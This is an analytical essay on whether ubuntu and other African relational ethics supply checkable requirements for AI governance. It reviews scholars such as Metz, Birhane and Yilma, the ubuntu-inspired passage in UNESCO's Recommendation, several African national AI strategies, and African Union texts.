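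Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that ubuntu is the remedy. Adding an African concept helps only if AI ethics is missing a concept, and a committee in Geneva could add a paragraph on ubuntu without consulting any Africans. If the problem is that nobody listens to Africans, the remedy is to listen to them, including Matolino, who thinks ubuntu is obsolete, and Egyptians who have given it little thought.

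In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) extends the argument to Indigenous peoples generally. She argues that initiatives "for people" or "for good" fail by their own standards because they rest mainly on Western ideas of personhood and identity. She proposes using Indigenous and Western knowledge side by side, an approach that Mi'kmaw elders in Canada call Two-Eyed Seeing. This avoids replacing one dominant ethics with another but gives ubuntu no special place.

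### Rationality and relationality

In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi argues that AI grew out of a traditional Western view of the person as a rational being, and that its builders, in trying to reproduce reasoning, also adopted a habit of excluding people who supposedly reason less well. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi instead identifies personhood with the effort to bring out the relations between human beings.

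Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) summarises Mhlambi's thesis as the claim that the harms of automated decision-making are, in essence, violations of relational personhood. For example, a welfare office might replace its caseworkers with a risk score. An applicant with a wrong score suffers an injustice on any theory, but on Mhlambi's view even an applicant with an accurate score may lose something, because nobody in the office now has to get to know her.

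In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, Mhlambi said that builders should focus on the dignity of everyone their AI affects. He added that a process that seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine. This implies a duty to seek agreement among the people affected before going ahead. A regulator couldn't enforce that duty as it stands, because Mhlambi leaves open who counts as affected, how much agreement is enough, and when discussion may end.

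The history behind the thesis is also selective. Utilitarians have greatly influenced thinking about AI, and they base moral standing on pleasure and pain, or on satisfied preferences, rather than on reason. Metz criticises AI ethics for being too utilitarian, while Mhlambi criticises the field for tying personhood to rationality. Each may be right about some engineers, but their criticisms together make it hard to believe in a single Western foundation.

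In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021), a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, cites Mhlambi and widens the criticism. She contrasts a relational outlook with a rationalist one, which she traces through Newton and Descartes back to Plato. Rationalists try to know the world from a distance and look for what stays constant. On the relational view, people gain knowledge by dealing with each other and the world, so it matters who does the knowing.

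Birhane's argument for a duty starts from the observation that algorithms do the most harm to people at the margins of society. Because these people live with the harm, they can recognise it better than engineers can, so any attempt at a solution should begin with them. It should also begin with what the tool is for. If a program that screens job applicants rejects too many women, the usual repair is to adjust the data until the rejection rates match. Birhane would first ask why the data show this pattern, who benefits from predicting who is "employable", and whether employers would still use the corrected tool to shut people out.

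Birhane says she offers no guidelines or ready-made tools because she thinks the problems are too fluid for them. An agency could still turn her starting point into a rule, for example by requiring a ministry to record, before it buys a system, what the groups most exposed to the system said about it. But the rule would draw little on ubuntu, which she lists as one relational tradition among several, alongside complexity science and the work of the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin. She takes her main tenets from Afro-feminist thought, especially that of the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, and from enactivism, a theory in cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together.

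In *Against Relationality*, a 2023 reply, St. Johns objects that Birhane's method draws on the Western sources she blames. Birhane grants that the two outlooks have "fuzzy boundaries", so the objection does little to weaken her advice. It is a bigger problem for anyone who cites her to show that AI ethics needs African philosophy, because she reaches her conclusions largely without it.

### Metz on machines that maximise utility

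Metz's chapter comes closest to giving engineers instructions. He argues against programming machines to maximise utility, that is, to choose whatever is expected to produce the most good and the least harm for everyone in the long run. He thinks this was the dominant proposal at the time, partly because it counts everyone equally and seems to give programmers usable numbers. He treats the machines as tools, so any duties fall on the people who make them. He also rejects relativism, since majorities can be wrong, as many Americans once were about slavery. He draws on African ethics because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably contains some insight that outsiders can learn from.

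He gives four reasons, each with a case:

- **Human dignity.** A self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers, who will die unless it reaches the hospital in time. It can do so only by running down a pedestrian. Killing one person would save two, but it would violate the pedestrian's dignity. Many African thinkers base dignity on vital force, an energy that comes from God, while others base it on relationships. Metz's argument works with either.
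- **Group rights.** Foreign powers enslave a small African people and force it to mine minerals. If enough foreigners benefit, a utilitarian weapons system would side with them. Metz thinks it should help the people who rise up, and he cites the right of peoples to resist domination in the African Charter.
- **Family first.** A household robot can save either the owner's mother, who is old and sick, or a visitor, who is young and healthy. Utilitarian arithmetic may favour the visitor. Metz thinks the robot should save the mother, at least by default.
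- **Self-sacrifice.** A parent sets a care robot to rescue a sickly child first in a fire, even though the parent's survival would do slightly more good overall. Utilitarianism forbids this setting, and Metz thinks that it is surely permissible.

A regulator could check several of these by running the car in a simulator to see whether it ever hits a pedestrian to save its passengers, or by looking up the robot's default settings. Protecting the pedestrian isn't distinctively African, however. Metz concedes that followers of Kant accept both human dignity and self-sacrifice, but suggests that they may have more trouble with group rights and family obligations.

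The household default is therefore the best candidate for a distinct requirement. A manufacturer could fully comply with the OECD, UNESCO and EU texts and still sell a robot that ignored kinship. The rule would pass the test if a legislature adopted it and gave Metz's reason for it. But legislators would probably want to confine it to the home. Metz calls it patently unjust for officials to use public money to benefit their own families, and an ambulance service that put its dispatchers' relatives first would be as scandalous in Nairobi as in Oslo.

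Utilitarians have a good reply about the car. If cars ran people over whenever that would save more lives, people would be afraid to walk near roads, so a utilitarian would probably forbid it too. In a related case, where a sheriff frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing two others, Metz asks readers to assume that nobody will ever find out. That is a fair assumption about one sheriff's decision, but not about software that makes the same decision in every car that runs it. The utilitarian reply is weaker against the weapons case, where Metz can make the number of foreigners who benefit as large as he likes.

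A more practical limitation is that few AI systems in use today calculate anyone's welfare. A credit model, for example, predicts who will default, and its owner decides how to use the prediction. Metz's reasons apply to such a system only through the owner's goals.

### Inclusion, autonomy and explanation

Gwagwa and colleagues propose a more modest role for ubuntu. They think it can guide people in applying principles such as justice, rather than replace those principles. It would describe the virtues people need, the procedures they should follow and the results they should aim for.

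Their main concern is exclusion. Chipmakers need Congolese cobalt and developers train algorithms on African data, but most of the wealth ends up elsewhere. They describe three groups whom AI developers neglect: the uncounted, who appear in no database; the unaccounted, who appear only in part because they are less connected; and the discounted, who appear in full but have too little money to interest companies or governments. Gwagwa attended United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia where participants agreed that Africans should settle on a set of values before developing the technology.

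If my humanity depends on yours, I can't be content with a system that enriches me and leaves you out. It follows fairly directly that those who profit from AI should give Africans a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. Gwagwa and colleagues ask for guidelines on how to include people whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions, but they don't write them, so regulators have no standard to check companies against yet. A usable rule would have to specify what a company owes to the people whose data it uses, which some African data licences now try to do.

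Gwagwa and colleagues also accept that relational ethics is not unique to Africa. Their case for ubuntu is partly symbolic. They argue that taking a value from the world's poorest region would itself be a form of inclusion. That is a reasonable courtesy, but it is an equally good reason to adopt any other African value.

Mhlambi and Tiribelli argue in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) that the principle of autonomy, as AI guidelines usually state it, misses many of the ways people lose control over their lives, including harms linked to the legacy of colonisation. They propose relational autonomy, which they derive from both ubuntu and Western moral philosophy. On this view, how freely someone can choose depends on her relations with others and the conditions she lives in.

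Suppose a farmer taps "I agree" in the only app the local buyer uses to pay for crops. Nobody has coerced her, so on the usual view her consent is valid. On the relational view, it matters that she had no other buyer and how this one came to have so much power. A company would therefore have a duty to make sure people have a real choice before it relies on their consent. An inspector could check part of this by finding out whether the farmer could have refused and still sold her crop. But European data protection law already treats consent as invalid if refusing it carries a penalty. The newer part of the proposal, which concerns history and power, would be much harder to inspect.

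Relational autonomy also carries the risk that a community will coerce people in the name of guiding them. Gwagwa and colleagues quote Ikuenobe's account, in which the community helps or guides people to choose the things they need for their own life plans. A widow whose field lay in the path of a village canal, for example, might see such guidance as pressure to give up her land.

In 2021, two South African researchers, Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman, asked whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt explicability, a principle from the European framework AI4People that covers making a system intelligible and making clear who is accountable for it. According to Gwagwa and colleagues, Carman and Rosman call for care with principles that may not be universal, particularly given Africa's history of imposed values. They also think that respect for autonomy may not fit communal decision-making.

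People everywhere want to know why a machine turned them down, but they may differ on who should hear the explanation. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) discusses Cornelius Ewuoso's work on medical AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. Ewuoso argues that such systems interrupt the flow of information between machine, clinician and patient, blur responsibility and make informed decisions harder. He thinks explanations are necessary but not sufficient where religion or family roles matter to the patient. One way to act on this would be to require hospitals to explain an AI system's advice to any relatives the patient names. An inspector could check that easily, and the patient would keep control over who hears the advice.

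### Could a robot belong to the community?

In 2022, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors explored whether a machine could gain moral standing by relating well to people, if people themselves become persons through their relations. They argue that ubuntu would give moral standing to Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, because she is devoted to the girl she looks after. They would not give it to Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, who is highly intelligent but lacks solidarity with human beings. They also compare robots with humans in a case where someone has to choose between them. They conclude that many Western accounts of moral standing miss something important, and that global frameworks for designing social robots should make more use of the African view.

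John-Stewart Gordon questioned in the title of his reply whether this account is "a step back". If the account gives moral standing to helpful robots but not to aloof ones, it isn't obvious why hermits and newborn babies should have it. Menkiti's view of personhood led to a similar problem. A defender could answer, as Metz does in his work on moral status, that moral standing depends on the capacity for communal relationships, whether or not someone uses it. But then we need to know whether Klara really has that capacity or only behaves as if she did, and a relational account was meant to avoid such questions about a machine's inner life.

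Mark Coeckelbergh had argued for years that a robot's standing depends on how people relate to it, not on its internal properties. His 2022 article "The Ubuntu robot" focuses more on dialogue between cultures. Yilma reports that Coeckelbergh thinks ubuntu has probably faded as a major value system in most of Africa. Such a decline would matter less to Coeckelbergh than to Jecker and her co-authors, since a philosopher can learn from a tradition that few people still follow. None of the three positions gives regulators a rule they can check compliance with.

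### Is ubuntu too vague, too regional, or just a buzzword?

Yilma doubts that this work adds up to an African ethics of AI. Gwagwa and others have explained ubuntu by listing ideals such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus. Yilma considers these lists generic, because each ideal needs defining as much as ubuntu does. Writers have called ubuntu an ideology, a worldview, a doctrine and an ethic, and have applied it to subjects as different as national reconciliation and business.

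Yilma's best objection is that it isn't clear what a software developer should do with the sentence "a person is a person through other persons". He accepts that value-sensitive design, an engineering method for building values into products, can work in fields such as healthcare, but he points out that it works only when the values are clear enough to build in.

He also considers ubuntu regional, citing his survey of national AI strategies, almost none of which reflect it. Some scholars who defend African values also limit what they count as African ethics. In Segun's *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (2024), the term covers only ideas that fairly represent the collectivist outlook of many peoples south of the Sahara. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that bioethicists who treat ubuntu as the only African contribution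 overlook a line of African thinkers who start from movement and from encounters with strangers.

Nyamnjoh's 2025 essay for Afrika Techno Policy criticises how scholars use the word "ubuntu". According to the essay, they describe the problems of AI, such as bias, opacity and the extraction of African data, then bring in ubuntu as a counterpoint and praise care, harmony and shared responsibility. The discussion often stalls there because they never show how ubuntu would change the analysis or the decision. Akpah's *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* is a fairly clear example. It discusses bias, accountability and transparency, then recommends communalism, respect for dignity and participation. Its practical suggestions include community forums and public hearings, which any supporter of democracy could propose without drawing on ubuntu.

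Nyamnjoh also identifies work in which ubuntu contributes more, most promisingly on consent to the use of data. Data about one person usually reveal something about others, and companies learn most by combining the data of many people. The results often reinforce existing inequalities. One person's consent therefore can't justify everything a company does with her data, and privacy has to include some collective oversight. Such oversight would give the village in the phone company example a way to state its complaint. But Nyamnjoh notes that feminist ethics and other relational theories support the same conclusion.

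Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) treat pollution from AI infrastructure as damage to an order that includes ancestors and future generations. They consider leaving Africans with the environmental harm from AI a moral breach as well as a regulatory failure. Nyamnjoh finds this argument forceful but thinks they offer little procedure.

### Replies

Defenders of ubuntu can reasonably say that every value is vague until somebody specifies it. Fairness is the best example. Statisticians have proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, then unless a court's score predicts reoffending perfectly, it can't both mean the same thing for each group and make errors at the same rates in each. Somebody has to choose between the two, and the word "fairness" doesn't settle which. Dignity is also vague, and judges have spent decades working out what it forbids. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the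 Introduction of AI in Healthcare* cites a similar comparison by Mawere and Mubaya, who point out that people widely accept democracy although no one applies it universally.

This is a good answer to the claim that ubuntu could never guide AI policy, but it doesn't show that ubuntu guides policy now. Fairness became more precise because legislators, courts and statisticians argued about real cases for a long time, and comparable work on ubuntu and AI has barely begun. Yilma would probably agree, since he ends by calling for scholars and policymakers to define African AI ethics and work out how it applies.

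The regional objection matters less to a national government than to the African Union. Metz counts a value as African even if some Africans reject it and people elsewhere share it, so a South African ministry can rely on ubuntu whether or not Algerians share it.

Yilma may be asking for too much on design. Nobody writes software directly from the phrase "human dignity" either. Developers rely on statutes, technical standards and tests that put the 

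principle into practice, and somebody could write similar ones for ubuntu.

Some authors think that searching for checkable rules misses the point. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* builds on the work of Gwagwa and colleagues and argues that governance can't consist of risk checklists. Many existing governance models assume strong regulators, good infrastructure and a domestic AI industry, which many African countries lack. Birhane likewise asks her field to accept criticism that comes without solutions. Both arguments have merit, and a critic who persuades a ministry not to buy a harmful system has done something useful. But if the ministry does buy a system, its officials need to know what to put in the contract.

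### Relational values as steps in design

Amugongo and colleagues have made one of the most detailed attempts to supply such steps. They see trust as a moral relationship that people maintain over time, and they think European and international frameworks treat it instead as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and design publicity, which means telling people in advance how and why developers built a system as they did. They apply these principles to the stages of agile software development, a common way of building software in short, repeated cycles.

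One of their two scenarios concerns an AI tool that helps doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics. Before anyone writes code, patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers agree on a goal, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without worse outcomes. Community members then vet the data the developers want to use, including past prescriptions and patients' other illnesses. Patients can decide how others reuse their data and can refuse without penalty. Clinicians and patients help to design the tool's explanations and to choose the measures of success. These include delays in treatment and alert fatigue, which occurs when doctors see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. After launch, the team audits the tool regularly and restores the last stable version if an update makes it less accurate. A committee of all the groups also reviews its performance.

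Many of these steps would be good practice even without ubuntu. Design publicity comes from work by Loi and colleagues, and human-computer interaction researchers have long designed systems with their users. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may overlap with others. Their most distinctive proposal is collective informed consent, which would require the agreement of a community as well as each patient. They also want regulations to require developers to work with the communities their systems affect.

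A rule that required developers to obtain and record a community's consent could pass the test for a distinct requirement. It would name an actor, an inspector could ask for the record, and a developer could satisfy the three international texts with individual consent alone. Amugongo and colleagues also derive community consent from African relational ethics. But the rule would be difficult to apply when people disagree. A patient may want to share her records after the community has refused, or a chief may agree on behalf of women whom nobody asked. Before a regulator could use the rule, somebody would have to decide who speaks for the community and whether a refusal is final.

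A medical AI system may identify a patient's risk correctly and recommend the best treatment on the evidence, but ignore her family duties, her religion or her ability to follow the treatment. *Beyond the Algorithm* suggests a further question that an auditor could ask: does the recommendation support the relationships that her care depends on? On a relational view, the hospital should ask this too. It can measure part of the answer by counting how many patients manage to follow the advice.

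There is little evidence so far that any of this works. Amugongo and colleagues use their scenarios in healthcare and education as illustrations, not trials. They cite a survey of Africans with an educational interest in AI, which two of them conducted with a third researcher. Respondents' trust in AI varied a good deal by field, and they trusted AI in healthcare more than AI that uses personal data. The second finding is puzzling because medical AI usually depends on personal data. It suggests that people's general statements about trust may not predict how they would treat a particular tool.

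A proper trial would introduce the same antibiotic tool in two sets of similar clinics, with community vetting in only one set. After a year, researchers could compare prescriptions, delays and patients' trust. They would also need to record how often communities objected and whether the developers changed anything in response.

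## UNESCO and the first national strategies, 2018 to 2023

While scholars were still debating what ubuntu might require of AI developers, diplomats were negotiating a text that drew on it. In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all its regions to draft the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Yilma counts six Africans among them, a quarter of the group, which is slightly below Africa's share of UNESCO's member states.

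### How ubuntu entered the UNESCO text

The Recommendation draws on ubuntu, without using the word, to explain one of its four values, living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. UNESCO first asks everyone involved in making or using AI to help ensure such societies. It then describes people as parts of a greater whole and says that living together requires an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". Finally, it says that AI should promote peace, inclusiveness and justice, and should not segregate people, treat them as objects or turn groups against each other.

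During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked where the passage about the greater whole came from. In UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded that it came from ubuntu. She quotes three scholars in support, including the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, whom she calls Samuel Mbithi. She presents his line "I am, because we are" as a translation of ubuntu, although Mbiti wrote it about African societies in general. Her report is therefore better evidence of what inspired the passage than of what ubuntu means.

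Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who was on the expert group, gives a slightly different account. Yilma quotes her as writing that the group added the clause to incorporate both ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. The two accounts are compatible, but hers makes it harder to tell what ubuntu contributed to the passage.

The experts wrote the first draft in about six weeks, working online because of the pandemic. They revised it after a public consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments, and then member states negotiated the final wording.

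| Version | Name of the value | The greater whole | What people's relations should tend towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Living in harmony | Is diminished when others are diminished | Not stated |
| September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | Is diminished when others are diminished | Consensus with others and harmony with nature |
| November 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Thrives when all its parts can thrive | Care for others and for nature |

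The line about the greater whole in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) closely resembles Desmond Tutu's description of ubuntu in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999). Tutu wrote that a person with ubuntu knows that she belongs to a greater whole and is diminished when others are diminished. The word "consensus" first appears in UNESCO's September version, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

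The negotiators removed "harmony", "consensus" and "diminished" from the passage, the words that tied it most closely to ubuntu. Metz bases his whole principle on harmony, and he lists the preference for consensus among the judgments more common in Africa than in the West. The negotiators also added a warning that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making" and dropped a reference to harm to "humankind as a collective". The rapporteur's report doesn't explain these changes. One plausible reason is that governments can use "harmony" to justify silencing critics, which is also a common worry about ubuntu.

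The negotiators also considered conflicts between ethical values and rights. According to UNESCO, some member states feared that ethics might supplant human rights law, and members insisted on ranking human rights law first. Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights" from a paragraph on local customs and religious traditions, but the other states kept it. Ranking rights first goes further than Gyekye, who gave the community and individual rights equal standing. Any influence ubuntu had on the Recommendation did not include Menkiti's view that duties to the community come first.

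### What depends on the passage

UNESCO says the Recommendation's policy actions put its values and principles into practice, so in a loose sense every later duty rests partly on this value, though none of them cites it.

The closest link is a rule that whoever chooses an AI method should make sure it doesn't infringe the Recommendation's "foundational values". A social media company would breach this rule if it chose a ranking system that holds people's attention by promoting ethnic insults, because the passage asks that AI not turn groups against each other. But UNESCO provides no way to measure how far a ranking system divides people, and the principle that contains this rule already asks for steps to prevent harm to communities and society at large.

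Three other duties resemble the passage. Countries that lead in technology have a "responsibility of solidarity" towards those furthest behind, which should get a share of the benefits of AI. The September 2020 draft called this an obligation, and neither version specifies how much anyone should share. Governments should also write guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people, and ensure that those who build or use AI in health care consider the importance of a patient's relationships with family and staff.

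Of the three duties, a follower of ubuntu would be most likely to write the one on health care. But someone outside that tradition might write it too, and UNESCO doesn't derive it from the passage on interconnected societies. The negotiators could have deleted that passage without changing any of the three duties. So apart from the warning about dividing people, the Recommendation uses ubuntu as framing.

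An African health ministry that asks hospitals to take family relationships into account adds little to what UNESCO already asks, even if the ministry gives ubuntu as its reason. To add a distinct requirement, the ministry would have to specify something UNESCO leaves open, such as which relatives a hospital must consult and when.

UNESCO reports that all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. African governments that wrote AI strategies after November 2021 had therefore already accepted a text that contained some ubuntu ideas. They could have quoted the passage or made its requirements more specific with little political risk.

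### Yilma's survey of five strategies

Yilma looked for ubuntu, other indigenous values and a common African position on AI ethics in the AI strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Ghana, Benin and Rwanda. These were the only African countries with a national strategy available in English when he wrote. Algeria and Senegal had published theirs only in French, and Ethiopia had reportedly adopted one without publishing it.

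| Strategy | Provision for ethics | Outside models or partners | Indigenous values, according to Yilma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics, with no author or date | Policies of Western countries, mainly OECD members | None |
| Egypt, 2019 | None in the strategy; a 2023 charter adds five principles | OECD, UNESCO and EU guidelines | None |
| Ghana, 2022 | Plans to circulate guidance to developers and users | OECD and UNESCO guidelines; Smart Africa | None |
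| Benin, 2023 | Asks for a law on impact analysis and monitoring | None that he identifies | Concepts associated with ubuntu, without the word |
| Rwanda, 2023 | Promises practical ethics guidelines | International bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO | None |

Egypt came closest to promising an African position. In the preface to its strategy, Egypt's president pledged to lead and coordinate African and Arab voices in line with shared "needs, aspirations, values and principles". The strategy doesn't say what the shared values are. Egypt's 2023 charter was meant to give the country's own interpretation of international guidelines, including UNESCO's. The charter's principles are human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability, and safety and security, which are general enough for any OECD member to adopt. It contains nothing like UNESCO's passage on interconnected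 societies.

The absence of African ethical traditions from Ghana's strategy is more surprising than their absence from Egypt's. Ghana's drafters could have used Gyekye's well-known account of community and rights, which he developed from Akan thought, without borrowing the southern African term ubuntu. They planned instead to review and circulate the OECD and UNESCO guidelines. If they carried out the plan, Ghanaian developers would have received the few lines in UNESCO's guidelines that were inspired by ubuntu.

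Yilma treats Benin as the only exception. Its strategy calls for legislation requiring AI systems to take account of "key concepts", including people, the planet, peace and solidarity. Yilma considers these largely similar to values that writers associate with ubuntu, but notes that the strategy neither mentions ubuntu nor explains how the concepts would guide anyone.

This is probably too generous to the strategy. The list begins with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, which are four of the five headings of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The rest follows, almost in order, the principles that Jobin and colleagues counted in their 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, from transparency to solidarity. Yilma himself doubts elsewhere in the article that solidarity is an indigenous African value.

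He also cites a study of proverbs as evidence that concepts related to ubuntu are prominent in some of Benin's languages. The study's title refers to "Benin and Yoruba cultures" in Nigerian novels, where "Benin" probably means the Edo people of Benin City, in Nigeria, rather than the Republic of Benin. Without the proverbs, there is little reason to think that Benin's drafters had ubuntu in mind. Probably none of the five strategies reflects it.

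Even an accurate count would support only modest conclusions. Yilma read only five texts, all from before the later wave of African strategies. He required texts to be in English, which excluded Senegal, where drafters might have turned to *teranga*. The strategies of Mauritius and Egypt predate UNESCO's passage and almost all the scholarship on ubuntu and AI, so those governments can hardly have rejected a proposal that nobody had yet made. Only Ghana, Benin and Rwanda could have accepted or rejected it, and three countries are too few to show what African governments generally do.

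### The dispute over Rwanda

Two scholars disagree about whether Rwanda's policy draws on ubuntu. The abstract of Gbadegesin's *Culturally Anchored Artificial intelligence (AI)*, an article in the University of Ibadan's law journal, describes Rwanda's strategy as a successful example of incorporating ubuntu principles. Yilma finds no reference in the policy to ubuntu or any other indigenous ethical system.

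Yilma is right. *The National AI Policy* (2023) of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation doesn't use the word "ubuntu" or name any other African ethical idea. Its stated mission is to use AI to grow the economy, improve quality of life and position Rwanda as a global innovator in responsible and inclusive AI. Most of its six priorities concern skills, computing infrastructure, data and the adoption of AI by government and business. The Rwandan state readily uses tradition in other fields, but the policy doesn't mention the *gacaca* community courts that the state set up to try suspects after the 1994 genocide, or *umuganda*, the monthly communal work that the state organises.

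The published policy consists of an executive summary and a condensed implementation plan. It refers readers to a longer policy document and to separate ethics guidelines from the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA). A passage on ubuntu in either of those documents would weaken Yilma's finding, but Gbadegesin doesn't quote one.

The rest of Gbadegesin's article also contradicts the abstract. In the section on Rwanda, Gbadegesin writes that the assimilation of communal values rooted in ubuntu "is still unfolding". Rwanda's policy does badly on the three themes Gbadegesin chose to represent ubuntu: it doesn't give villages or farming communities ownership of data that others collect from them, it defines no programmes to repair harm, and it leaves out traditional knowledge.

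The method may explain the mistake. Gbadegesin, the only coder, looked for values such as communal welfare, which a policy can seem to contain if it promises inclusive growth. The OECD makes the same promise, and that is not evidence that it has adopted ubuntu. Yilma made a similar mistake with Benin. Searching for themes makes ubuntu very easy to find, because many of its themes are common to most of the world's ethical traditions.

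Rwanda's policy contains duties that outsiders could check. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation assigns each activity to a lead institution. RURA is to hold an annual forum where companies and the public discuss how the ethics guidelines work in practice, and to publish a new version of the guidelines every three years. The ministry is to add AI ethics to the responsibilities of digital officers across government. A reader could connect the annual forum with ubuntu's preference for discussion and consensus, but the ministry didn't. Texts that invoke ubuntu usually lack the named institutions and deadlines found in Rwanda's policy, which doesn't invoke an African value.

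### The Smart Africa Blueprint

In 2021 Smart Africa, a Kigali-based alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, issued a blueprint on AI for Africa. It was meant to encourage a common African position by giving governments a template for national strategies. South Africa led the work, Germany paid for it, and the working group's members came from several sectors and countries. According to Yilma, Rwanda also contributed.

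The blueprint advises governments to include an ethical framework in their strategies and recommends a regional body for AI policy. Yilma reports that it proposes no ethical principles of its own and contains no trace of ubuntu. By 2021, South African judges had been citing ubuntu for more than 25 years, and the *Beadica* judgment on contracts had come out only a year earlier. Yilma takes ubuntu's absence from the blueprint as a sign that it isn't very prominent even in southern Africa.

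That inference is weak. A committee writing a template for both Algeria and Zambia has good reason to leave out a value from one region, even if its chair respects that value. The chair was also acting for a government, whereas South Africa's case law on ubuntu comes from courts. The omission is better evidence about the people who write digital policy than about South Africans in general.

The blueprint's influence is clearest in Ghana. The cover of Ghana's strategy lists Smart Africa as a co-author, and the text discusses the blueprint at length. Yilma suggests that this influence helps explain why Ghana paid so little attention to ethics. It may explain why the strategy lacks African principles, since the blueprint had none, but it can't fully explain the lack of an ethical framework, because the blueprint recommended that governments write one.

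### Why the drafters left ubuntu out

Yilma partly blames the strategies' limited treatment of ethics on who drafted them. Digital ministries led the drafting in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda, and senior officials wrote the Mauritian strategy. He thinks that teams with ethicists on them would have given ethics more room. UNESCO's experience offers some support, since a group that included at least one African philosopher put ubuntu into its first draft. But UNESCO had asked that group for a text only about ethics. A digital ministry also has to cover broadband, training and investment, so its treatment of ethics would probably be shorter whoever wrote it.

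Drafting by digital ministries is a less complete explanation in Rwanda's case. The government made ethics one of six priorities and consulted more than 120 people in eight workshops, yet the published text does not mention ubuntu. Ministry drafting may explain why a strategy contains little about ethics, but not why the drafters chose the ethics they did.

Another explanation is that ubuntu is more common in some parts of Africa than in others. This fits Egypt well, which most definitions of African ethics exclude, and Mauritius, where about two-thirds of the population is of Indian descent. It fits Rwanda and Ghana less well, because Yilma cites studies that describe ubuntu as part of local life there. It also doesn't explain why none of the five governments named a value of its own. Egypt, for example, could have drawn on Egyptian or Islamic ethics even if ubuntu has little presence there.

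Yilma adds that ubuntu may have been too vague for drafters to use. Vagueness seems unlikely to have stopped them, because "inclusive" is about as vague and appears in the mission statement of Rwanda's policy.

The most direct evidence is for the use of foreign models. The Mauritian working group compared itself mainly with OECD countries. Egypt's charter emphasises the country's adherence to the OECD Principles. Ghana circulated guidelines from the OECD and UNESCO. Rwanda wrote its policy with help from Germany's development agency and The Future Society, an international non-profit, and the policy's list of abbreviations includes Singapore's National AI Office. These models could matter even if no foreign partner objected to ubuntu, because officials who start from other countries' documents tend to keep those documents' headings.

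Rwandan officials may have wanted to write their AI policy in terms that the OECD already uses. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation plans to measure its success partly by the country's place in a global index of AI readiness and by the number of international AI governance bodies it joins. It also hopes to attract cloud companies and foreign researchers. Officials with those targets have good reason to use familiar terms, and little to gain from explaining an African concept to investors.

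## African Union texts on AI, 2019 to 2026

The African Union has more reason than a national ministry to explain what is African about its AI policy, because it negotiates for all its member states and needs a position of its own.

African Union bodies have been promising a charter on ethical AI for years. In *Strategic paradox*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, including a 2018 proposal for a Pan-African Charter on Ethical AI. Apart from the Continental Strategy and a few directives, most are broader digital policies or communiqués. Turobov finds non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. Under these conditions, a promise can appear in one document and be missing from the next without anyone formally dropping it.

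### From a common stance to "African AI ethics"

In 2019, African communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and called for a working group on AI. They wanted it to study a common African stance, a framework for training people across the continent, and a think tank that would recommend projects. Egypt chaired the group. According to Yilma and Wodajo, its stated mission was to unify views and develop a single African strategy.

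Yilma points out that nobody knew at the time whether a common stance would include ethics. The African Union's cybersecurity experts thought it should, declaring that "we need to articulate our own philosophy, ethics" and policies on AI. Yilma dates their statement to 2019, while Turobov dates it to 2022.

In Resolution 473, adopted in 2021, the African Commission asked the states that have joined the African Charter to address epistemic injustice by seriously considering African "values, norms and ethics" when they write rules for AI. The preamble lists ubuntu along with a communitarian ethos, freedom from domination of one people by another, and freedom from racial and other discrimination. A footnote describes ubuntu as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other".

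Yilma finds this more instructive than most attempts to explain ubuntu, but still muddled. The Commission lists a communitarian ethos separately from ubuntu, which is itself communitarian. He also thinks freedom from domination and freedom from discrimination are universal principles, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

He is right about discrimination, but the domination of one people by another is different. The Universal Declaration mainly protects individuals, while the African Charter also gives rights to peoples and forbids one people to dominate another. Other treaties recognise the self-determination of peoples, so the idea isn't exclusively African, but it is the most specific item on the list. It could support a complaint that foreign companies control most of the recorded speech in a language whose speakers have no say in how the recordings are used.

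The request to consider African values is clearly based on those values, but compliance is very hard to check. A government could seriously consider ubuntu and still copy the EU AI Act. For outsiders to check, the Commission would have needed to ask for public evidence, such as an explanation of which values the government considered and what it changed as a result.

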